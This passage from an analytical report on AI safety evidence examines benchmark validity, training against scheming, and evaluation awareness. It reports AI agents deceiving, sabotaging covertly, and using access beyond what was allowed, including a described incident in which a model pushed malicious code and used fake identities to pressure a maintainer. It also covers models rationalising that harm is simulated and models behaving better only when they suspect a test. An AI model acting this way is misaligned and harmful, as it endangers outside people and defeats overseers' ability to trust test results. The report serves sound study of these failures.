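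Data filtering is a partial safeguard for specialised biological knowledge. It made that knowledge much harder to recover than earlier methods did, but it fails when the user supplies text containing the knowledge, and the strongest evidence for it comes from its own developers. O'Brien and Casper led that work and are also the 2026 review's first two authors, so the review's favourable account isn't independent confirmation. Removing cyberattack skills is still an unsolved problem. Attackers and defenders use the same knowledge of software flaws, and researchers haven't established whether filtering can separate the two uses.

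### What developers of open-weight models report

Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, with published results from fine-tuning attacks run before its release. OpenAI reported those tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Casper and colleagues report that data filtering was ineffective in those tests, unlike in *Deep Ignorance*. Their survey seems to cover mainly models from 2025, so it may miss newer models that were tested this way.

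*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) similarly found no sign in companies' public documents that the leading developers rigorously test what their models can do once someone has removed the safeguards. It adds that Meta generally published no figures for dangerous capabilities when it evaluated its Llama models. Developers may run tests that they don't publish, but users and regulators can't check those.

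Several major developers say they filter hazardous material out of their training data. O'Brien and colleagues compared these statements in 2025 and found that none gave precise details of what the company had removed, how much, by what method, or how it had checked the result. Without these details, outsiders can't tell why filtering failed for gpt-oss. OpenAI may have removed too little, a more capable model may be able to work out missing facts from harmless text, or there may be some other reason.

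## Safety benchmarks that track general ability

A low score on the WMDP questions can mean that a developer has removed hazardous knowledge from a model, or just that the model was never very capable. Many other safety benchmarks have the opposite problem, because a model can do better on them simply by being more capable. To measure how common this is, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with the models' general ability. The two were highly correlated for about half of the benchmarks. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety.

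### From test scores to a correlation

Ren and colleagues took 26 open-weight chat models and collected their scores on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They standardised each benchmark by subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation, so that a test with widely spread scores wouldn't count for more than one with closely bunched scores. Then they calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of the benchmarks on which the models differ most. It captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' scores. A model's capability score is its value on this combination:

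capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂,

where each z is a standardised score and each w is the weight of that benchmark.

Scores on each safety benchmark were reversed where necessary so that higher always meant safer. The Spearman correlation then measured how closely each benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

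An invented example with four models and only two capability tests shows the arithmetic.

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −1.70 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 30 | −0.32 | 45 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 20 | −0.06 | 40 | 80 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 2.08 | 65 | 60 |

Model A's standardised scores are −1.34 for knowledge and −1.07 for mathematics. When there are only two tests and they are positively correlated, both weights are 1/√2, or about 0.707, so A's capability score is 0.707 × (−1.34 − 1.07) ≈ −1.70. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, the Spearman correlation is

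1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

On truthfulness, only B and C are out of order, so the sum of d² is 2 and the correlation is 0.8. On jailbreak resistance, the sum is 10 and the correlation is 0. Four models are far too few for a real study, since a random order would give a correlation of 0.8 or more one time in six.

### Knowledge of ethics and resistance to jailbreaks

| Property | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
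|---|---|---|
| Ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.81 |
| Bias | BBQ, answer given in the text | 0.77 |
| Bias | BBQ, answer missing from the text | −0.37 |
| Jailbreak resistance | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy (repeating the answer a user prefers) | Questions written by a model | −0.67 |
| Hazardous knowledge | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

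Ren and colleagues treat anything below 0.40 as a low correlation. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. ETHICS and TruthfulQA followed the capability score more closely than four of the twelve capability benchmarks that make up the score. (Two of the team, Steven Basart and Dan Hendrycks, had helped to create ETHICS, so this wasn't a flattering result for their own work.)

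The two versions of BBQ help explain the pattern. Each question describes two people and asks something that invites a stereotype, such as which of them is strong. In one version the text doesn't contain the answer, so the model should reply that it can't tell. In the other it does, so a model that reads carefully will do well whether or not it is biased. ETHICS similarly tests whether a model recognises what most people consider wrong, which a capable but badly behaved model could also do. Scores on tests of how a model tends to behave, such as those for sycophancy, were much less correlated with capability or even got worse as it increased. Ren and colleagues offer this distinction only tentatively and advise researchers to measure the correlation every time.

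The correlation for WMDP is negative almost by definition, since more capable models know more, including about weapons. The correlations for jailbreaks are weak, and AISI later found a similarly weak correlation in the opposite direction in a contest to attack AI agents.

The correlation with general ability also depends on how answers are scored. When models wrote their own answers to the TruthfulQA questions, the correlation was 0.33 if an answer only had to be true, and 0.73 if it also had to be informative. When only truth counts, a weak model can get a perfect score by answering every question with "I have no comment".

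### How a larger model becomes a "safer" one

Suppose one company makes both C and D in the invented table, and D is simply a larger model trained on more text, with no safety research involved. The company could accurately announce that truthfulness rose from 40 to 65 and leave out that jailbreak resistance fell from 80 to 60. Readers would probably conclude that the company's safety research had succeeded.

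Google DeepMind did something similar when it reported the easier version of BBQ as a safety metric, according to Ren and colleagues. The benchmark's creators had included this version for comparison with the harder one and didn't present it as a measure of bias.

An unsuitable formula can have the same effect. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it expresses 70% confidence. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a model that always expresses the same confidence, the score is

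(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

Only the first term measures calibration. A weak model that is right 60% of the time and expresses 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. A stronger model that is right 95% of the time but expresses 85% confidence is worse calibrated, yet it has a better Brier score of about 0.06. Among the chat models, Brier scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. A measure based only on the first term had a correlation of 0.20, although this rose to 0.48 on a different set of questions.

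This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Ren and colleagues point out that people tend to count anything from a safety team as safety research, and that researchers have a reason to describe their work as safety research when they apply for grants. Companies also benefit from reporting numbers that make them look responsible.

### Is a gain from capability still a gain?

Someone who gets a correct medical answer instead of a false one benefits just as much if the improvement came from a larger model. Ren and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that if a property improves anyway as models grow, safety researchers can leave it to the people who make models more capable and work on problems that growth won't fix. They add that total risk can rise even while truthfulness improves, because the same growth gives models more hazardous knowledge.

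The objection therefore succeeds if the study is read as showing that safety methods are working, because that claim needs evidence that separates the effect of the methods from the effect of scale. But the claim that a model makes fewer false statements can still be a sound claim about safety, even if the improvement came entirely from scale.

A correlation alone can't provide that evidence in either direction. Developers may give their larger and newer models more safety training, which would explain part of the correlation. This is less likely for truthfulness, because TruthfulQA scores still had a 0.70 correlation with general ability across 27 base models, which haven't yet had the training that turns them into chat assistants.

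A benchmark that tracks general capability can still be useful for testing a method if researchers compare the same model with and without the method. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may work well for this. But they don't trust researchers to keep making the comparison, because image recognition researchers once introduced measures that controlled for capability, and later studies gradually stopped using them. This is a good reason to distrust a leaderboard, but a much weaker reason to distrust a single experiment that made the comparison.

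### How far the result depends on the models

The 26 chat models ranged from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion. When models differ that much in ability, almost any test that requires understanding the question will separate the large from the small. The correlation would probably be lower among the leading models of a single year, which are the ones buyers compare.

The 26 models also weren't independent cases, since eight were different sizes of Qwen 1.5. Even if they had been independent, a measured correlation of 0.40 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.7, and a measured 0.80 with one from about 0.6 to 0.9. The high correlations for ETHICS and TruthfulQA are therefore fairly secure, but a benchmark just below the 0.40 threshold may not differ much from one just above it. For BBQ questions with the answer missing, even the sign of the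 correlation varied, from 0.31 for base models to −0.37 for chat models.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer warning about small samples. It compares two benchmarks for AI agents. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if records of an agent's actions are unsafe, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. Among the first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records tended to do worse on AgentHarm, and the correlation of −0.64 suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The correlation between recognising harmless records and MMLU scores also fell, from 0.85 among nine models to 0.16 among 20.

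### Results for newer models

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, the closest repetition of the 2024 study, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They dropped eight benchmarks because the leading models barely differed from the median or formatting problems distorted the scores. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. The correlation was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, so a company couldn't use these tests to make a larger model look safer. The pattern was similar for models released before and after October 2024.

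Desai and colleagues also confirmed the problem with BBQ. Its accuracy score was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias score companies report for new commercial models.

Tests of refusal and over-refusal measured something distinct from capability, but their scores were strongly negatively correlated, since models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A company that improves its model's refusal score may only have made the model more cautious about all requests.

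Other recent studies find little connection between capability and safe behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents tend to use dangerous capabilities, and reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had used the same site, then called Chatbot Arena, as an alignment benchmark and found a correlation of 0.62 with capability. Researchers have thus used the same leaderboard to measure both safety and capability.

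Wang and colleagues measured capability with MMLU and a set of hard science questions. The correlation between capability and resistance to three jailbreaks was 0.08 among 21 models and 0.34 among 41. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 among 21 models, but only −0.16 among 40. Models of similar capability from different developers differed in safety, which fits AISI's view that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort companies put in. However, the sample included only a few models from each developer.

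*LPS-Bench* (2026) found a more positive relationship between capability and safety. On long tasks where an agent operates a computer, models that followed instructions better were generally safer, especially the proprietary ones. Companies that sell the strongest proprietary models may also train them more for safety, so this doesn't prove that capability made them safer. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) attributes differences between model generations largely to alignment methods and fine-tuning rather than to capability alone, but a ranking of finished models can't really separate these causes.

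In the newer studies, scores on tests of knowledge and reading still correlate with general capability, even when the tests are named for ethics or bias. Models' behavior when they are asked to help with harm or tempted to cause it correlates weakly and inconsistently with capability. These findings support a narrower conclusion than "half of safety benchmarks measure capability".

### Does a test measure what its name says?

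A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. A "safety test" that gave each model a random score would have a correlation of about zero. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method.

R-Judge has a less obvious flaw, which Wang and colleagues found in its main score, called F1. This score combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction p of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

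F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe without reading it gets an F1 score of 0.69. It would beat five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Psychologists call the missing quality construct validity, which a test has when it measures the property it is named for. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the largest review of construct validity in language model benchmarks, began with 46,114 papers from leading conferences. A keyword search and an automated screen reduced these to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers selected 445 benchmarks to examine.

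About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a definition that most people in the field would accept. About 53% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 35% compared it with other benchmarks that measure something similar. Only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models, so in the rest a reader can't easily tell whether a small lead was due to chance.

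Bean and colleagues recommend, among other things, that researchers define what they want to measure, test separately for skills that might interfere, and analyze the kinds of mistakes models make. For example, an error analysis could have exposed BBQ's weakness if many wrong answers came from misreading the text rather than from stereotypes.

These counts describe the field in general more than safety research, since only 8% of the benchmarks were about alignment. The review covers conference papers up to 2024 and omits tests that companies released without peer review, which are often the ones in system cards. When two reviewers examined the same paper, they agreed only moderately.

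*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks. It finds that 81% test only for risks that researchers had already defined, usually with fixed prompts, and that 79% rely mainly on pass or fail rates. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between more and less severe harm. A benchmark that doesn't make this distinction counts an insult and instructions for a weapon as one failure each, so its scores may be a poor measure of danger even if they don't correlate with capability.

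### Papers about models that are already out of date

Even a valid test can mislead if researchers run it on an old model and readers take the result to be about current AI. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in applied fields such as medicine, law, coding, education and science. They used a language model to extract the details from each paper and checked a sample of its readings against their own.

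They measured the gap between the best model in each paper and the best model available when the researchers ran the test. The measurements used an index from the research group Epoch AI on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year. An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general.

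The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave the test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. The median gap was only 3.52 points in the 746 papers that gave a usable date and tested a model with a score on the index. These papers may be more careful than average, or the assumed dates may make the other papers look worse than they are. The gap was positive with or without the papers whose dates were assumed.

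Gringras and Salahshoor emphasise that using an old model doesn't make a result wrong. They had expected papers with negative conclusions about AI to use more outdated models, but found no clear evidence of this.

Their audit covers tests of what models can do, so it doesn't measure how far safety research lags. Some safety research does use old models, such as the 2026 unlearning paper that relied on a model from 2023. Safety results from older models could overstate or understate the risk from newer ones. A newer model may resist an attack that worked on its predecessor, but it may also give a more useful answer if the attack succeeds, because jailbreaks reduce the abilities of the strongest models least.

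Settings can matter as much as dates. Among papers with readable full text that tested models with a reasoning mode, only about 21% stated whether it was on. Cisco got very different results for Grok with reasoning on and off, so omitting this setting can hide a large difference.

### Which claims of safety progress survive?

Claims of safety progress are most convincing when researchers compare results on the same model or on similar ones. Anthropic's filters stopped most of a prepared set of jailbreaks without any change to the underlying model, so greater capability can't explain the result. It also can't explain the results of the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, which compared models of equal size trained on filtered and unfiltered data.

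Claims that new models resist jailbreaks better also pass this particular check, because capability predicts resistance so poorly. The differences FAR.AI found between the leading companies' models are so large that capability is unlikely to explain them.

In 2024, more capable models tended to be more sycophantic, so if a more capable model is less sycophantic than its predecessor, that is quite good evidence of deliberate work to reduce sycophancy. The trend may have changed since then, so the comparison needs to use recent models.

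Higher scores on ETHICS, multiple-choice TruthfulQA or the easier version of BBQ aren't evidence that safety methods have advanced, unless the developer also tested the same model without those methods. The scores may still accurately show that a product makes fewer mistakes. To support a stronger claim, the developer could also publish the scores of other recent models of equal capability. If such models typically score 65 for truthfulness, a new model's score of 65 would be expected from its size and training, while a score of 75 would need another explanation, possibly safety work.

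## Training against deception when models recognise tests

Comparing the same model with and without safety training rules out greater capability as the reason for a better score. But the training may also have made the model better at recognising tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This is a particular problem for the claim that training can make a model less likely to deceive people or overstep its instructions, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested will score as well as one that always behaves well.

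OpenAI examined the claim with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that special training reduced the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% in o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini. A model acts covertly when it deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task. The researchers used covert actions as a stand-in for scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, explains in *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (2025) that current models don't pursue hidden goals consistently enough for researchers to measure scheming itself. The tests therefore used scenarios of perhaps five to ten steps.

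### How the training worked

The researchers wrote a short list of principles for the model. The first forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report violations, to ask for help when it can't comply, and not to excuse deception even for a good cause.

The model first attempted the training tasks with these principles in view. The researchers kept the attempts in which it both acted honestly and reasoned from the principles, then trained it to produce the same reasoning and actions without being shown the principles. In a final round of reinforcement learning, they rewarded honest actions and ignored the written reasoning because, according to Hobbhahn, rewarding the reasoning could teach a model to write whatever scores well.

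In the core training tasks, the model could finish the job only by secretly breaking a rule, so the right response was to refuse and tell someone. A model that refused everything would have got full marks on these tasks, so the researchers mixed in nearly identical tasks that the model could complete honestly.

The final tests were much more varied, with 26 evaluations and more than 180 environments built by different researchers using different methods. The behaviours tested included sabotage, deliberately poor performance and misreported facts, so memorising the training tasks would not have helped much. About six people spent several days reading the model's reasoning in every suspicious case, and they counted only cases where it plainly intended to deceive. Hobbhahn estimates that a looser count would roughly double all the rates, which would leave the thirtyfold reduction about the same.

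### Failures that remained

In some of the remaining cases the model never mentioned the principles, and in others it cited them and lied anyway. Very occasionally it made up a principle, for example claiming that the first rule required it to lie.

The researchers also trained a version of o4-mini to secretly sabotage a hypothetical GPT-5, then gave it the anti-deception training. Sabotage became much rarer, and the remaining sabotage was often open. In one case the model announced the sabotage beforehand and emailed people about it afterwards. A model that was only trying to look good to an evaluator would be unlikely to do that, so this is some evidence that the training changed more than the model's behaviour in obvious tests. But red-teamers could still find situations in which it sabotaged GPT-5 secretly.

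The effect also persisted when the researchers trained the model further on coding, using over 100 times as much computing power as the anti-deception training had used. The model's rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original rate of almost 9%.

The reduction was smaller on material closer to everyday use. In OpenAI's internal test based on real conversations, a model might, for example, claim to have fixed a user's code when it hasn't. Training cut deception on this test by a little over half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that the measurement methods differ too much for a direct comparison with the thirtyfold reduction, and it doesn't fully understand the gap. One possible reason is that the model recognised the artificial scenarios as tests.

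### How much did evaluation awareness explain?

Before the training, o3 wrote in about 2% of cases that someone was probably testing its honesty or alignment, compared with about 5% afterwards. This increase is too small to explain most of the fall in the rate of covert actions. Even if every newly suspicious run would otherwise have contained a covert action, suspicion would account for only about three of the 12.6 percentage points.

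That calculation covers only suspicions the model put into words, and Hobbhahn's team excluded ambiguous ones, such as a remark that the situation "might be a simulation". The model could also have reacted to signs of a test without mentioning them.

To test whether awareness affects behaviour, the researchers edited the model's reasoning and let it continue from there. When they removed signs of awareness, covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted such signs into reasoning that had none, covert actions fell from 24% to 18%. Awareness therefore reduces deception, but many of the covert actions happened even when the model had written that it was being tested.

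Ordinary training can raise test awareness much more than this anti-deception training did. In an internal OpenAI model with no safety training, awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during a long period of capability training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released soon after the study, verbalised test awareness in 54% of cases on the strictest measure. Hobbhahn said he no longer knew how to interpret that model's scores.

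The study also tested a relatively easy case, since nobody had instructed the models to resist the training. Hobbhahn calls the result a small step in the right direction. He thinks the results of the same training would be harder to interpret if the model were already highly aware, because it could learn to recognise what the training rewards and produce that.

### From 39% to 3.1%

Newer models have shown similarly large reductions. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its permitted area in 3.1% of test scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5 (*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The tests took place in a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened.

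Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Opus 5.5's similar result is mildly reassuring because it suggests that a model can score this well without showing such suspicion quite so often.

The 3.1% doesn't establish how often a model oversteps in ordinary work. Suppose, for example, that two models each suspect a test in 92% of test scenarios but in only 5% of ordinary tasks. Model A oversteps equally often whether or not it suspects a test. Model B never oversteps when it suspects a test, and otherwise behaves as badly as Mythos 5 did.

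| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rate when it suspects a test | 3.1% | 0% |
| Rate when it doesn't | 3.1% | 39% |
| Overall rate in testing | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Overall rate in ordinary use | 3.1% | 37% |

B's rate in testing is 0.08 × 39% ≈ 3.1%, because it misbehaves only in the 8% of scenarios that don't make it suspicious. In ordinary use, its rate is 0.95 × 39% ≈ 37%. A is a real improvement on Mythos 5, while B is mainly better at noticing tests.

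More generally, if a model suspects a test in a fraction s of scenarios, then

measured rate = s × (rate with suspicion) + (1 − s) × (rate without suspicion).

If a model suspects a share s of its tests, the rate in the tests it doesn't suspect is at most the measured rate divided by 1 − s. For a measured rate of 3.1%, the limit is 6.2% if the model suspects half of the tests and 31% if it suspects nine in ten. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If that share applied to Anthropic's scenarios, the limit would be about 78%.

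### Narrowing the range

These limits describe the worst case, which a developer could often rule out with data it already has. In the example, each model would treat about 80 of 1,000 test scenarios as ordinary work. Model A would be expected to overstep in two or three of those, and Model B in about 31. Publishing the overstepping rate for runs in which the model did not suspect a test would therefore reveal a great deal, even if such runs were rare.

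A model may have suspicions it doesn't write down, and the scenarios that seem most ordinary may also offer the least temptation. OpenAI and Apollo avoided the second problem by editing the model's reasoning, which let them compare behaviour in the same scenario. In their experiment, removing test awareness multiplied covert actions by about 1.8. If the same factor applied to Mythos 5.2, its rate would be just under 6%, still far below 39%. But there's no particular reason to expect the same factor in a different model, so someone would have to repeat the experiment on Mythos 5.2.

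More realistic tests also help, but Hobbhahn expects each one to stop working eventually as models get better at spotting artificial details. Records of what models did outside alignment tests are less likely to show behaviour put on for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million internal transcripts, conducted after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during cyber evaluations. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

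The search found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, but most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to reach an outside system. A useful incident rate would count only the runs in which it had that chance. The search also relied on a Claude model to recognise misconduct by Claude models, so an independent check would strengthen the evidence.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at AISI took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Each agent's task was to find a protected piece of data on a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer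 refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But the agent sometimes took unsanctioned actions even when its instructions were correct.

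AISI had not specifically told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. By the start of October it had restricted internet access, added live monitoring and could resume most of the work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

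### Replaying the attack

AISI then tried to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far, because the full record is too long. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary from just before the attack and let the model continue. A simulator supplied the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the real internet.

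The edits added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm someone and was outside the task. With 16 edits, it still attacked in every run they observed. They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

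Asking Mythos 5 only whether the attack was acceptable would not have revealed the danger. Five of the six other models tested also attacked in situations where they had said attacking would cause harm. Opus 5.5 was the exception, but its reasoning contained more remarks about being in an alignment test.

Mythos 5 often justified its actions with bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. They take this asymmetry as evidence of motivated reasoning, probably driven by training that rewards finishing the task. Hobbhahn had described something similar in o3 a year earlier.

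The title of Arghire (2026), *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, slightly simplifies what happened. In many of the replays the models never considered harm, but in others they raised the possibility of harm and then attacked anyway.

### Simulated attacks by eight models

To see whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated cyber challenges and measured how often models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

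| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
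| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two scores of 0% probably mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked too difficult, so it might attack more often if the task were easier or the model more capable. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the right reason for stopping, though that reason may not fully explain why it stopped.

Between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 the rate fell by a factor of 200. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the fall to better alignment. The 60% figure is therefore more reliable, because suspicion of a test is very unlikely to have improved it.

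A model can also suspect that its surroundings are fake without suspecting a test of its conduct. This may distort the result in the opposite direction, because a model that concludes its targets aren't real may attack more readily than it would in real life. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the simulator had made up the results it was seeing, so its 32% may be too high. But Mythos 5 attacked a real person in July while describing the people involved as "personas". Because a model can wrongly make the same excuse outside a simulation, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says the situation is simulated.

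### The model OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and had more difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

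This shows that the tests worked in one important sense, because they produced a result the company can't have wanted and the company acted on it despite the drawbacks. A failed alignment test is also more credible than a pass, because a model that recognises a test would normally behave better than usual. The main exception is a model that misbehaves because it thinks nothing in the test is real.

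But catching one bad model doesn't show how many others the tests miss. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, before its release, GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than OpenAI's earlier models in simulations with its cyber filters turned off. OpenAI may reasonably have judged that the filters and other precautions made the product as a whole acceptable to release, but the tests would not have shown that the model itself was safe.

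Repeated testing can also let an unsafe model through by chance. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing. If a developer retrains it after each failure without fixing the underlying problem, and each new version has the same independent chance of passing, the probability that at least one of five versions passes is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Whether that release is a success for the tests depends on whether the developers fixed the cause of the earlier failure and used tests they had not used in the repair.

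### AI agents as alignment researchers

If developers can measure a failure, they may be able to reduce it quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

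That is substantial progress on problems where an agent can try one method after another and a score shows which ones helped. No score shows whether a method has fixed a hidden failure. If a model deceives people only when it thinks nobody will check, a method that removes the deception will look as good as one that makes the model more careful about when to deceive. Searching harder could make things worse, because the agents would be choosing among more methods that improve only the score.

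The result may also not carry over from small models to large ones, which are better at recognising tests. The title's claim is suitably limited, since "well-characterized" excludes failures that researchers don't yet know how to define.

For problems without a reliable score, someone has to judge which research is worth doing, and AI models have been much less successful at this. Baig, Joren and Benton (*TASTE*, August 2026) asked models to choose between the two safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and one below it.

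### How experts interpret the falling rates

OpenAI described the thirtyfold reduction in September 2025 as "a significant win", but warned that evaluation awareness complicated it. Anthropic is fairly hopeful about its newer models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether improved training or evaluation awareness explains why those models behaved better after the July incident.

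There is a good case that alignment is tractable. The 2025 training reduced deception even in scenarios quite unlike those used in training, and most of the effect survived later training. The models' known awareness of being tested explained only a small part of the reduction. Since then, rates of other misbehaviour have fallen from one model to the next, and AI agents have found ways to reduce several failures at once. On this view, deception is a difficult engineering problem on which developers can keep making measurable progress.

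Hobbhahn accepts much of this evidence but is still worried. He said in October 2025 that the reduction was good by the usual standards of machine learning, but those standards were too low for a problem in which the model may be working against the test. In a September 2025 interview with Wiblin, he argued that models may be becoming aware of tests faster than researchers are improving them.

Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, is more pessimistic about the training itself. According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'*, he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. If so, some of the falling rates could be a result of that gaming.

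Both sides expect the rates on most current tests to keep falling, so further reductions on those tests won't settle the dispute. Rates from real work would be more informative. If serious incidents became rarer as models got more opportunities to cause them, that would favour the optimists. If incidents continued at the same pace while test scores improved, Christiano's explanation would look much more likely.

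AISI stated in December 2026 that alignment "is not solved". OpenAI has acknowledged that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use, and uses auditing agents to look for misbehaviour.

### Grades for known and hidden deception

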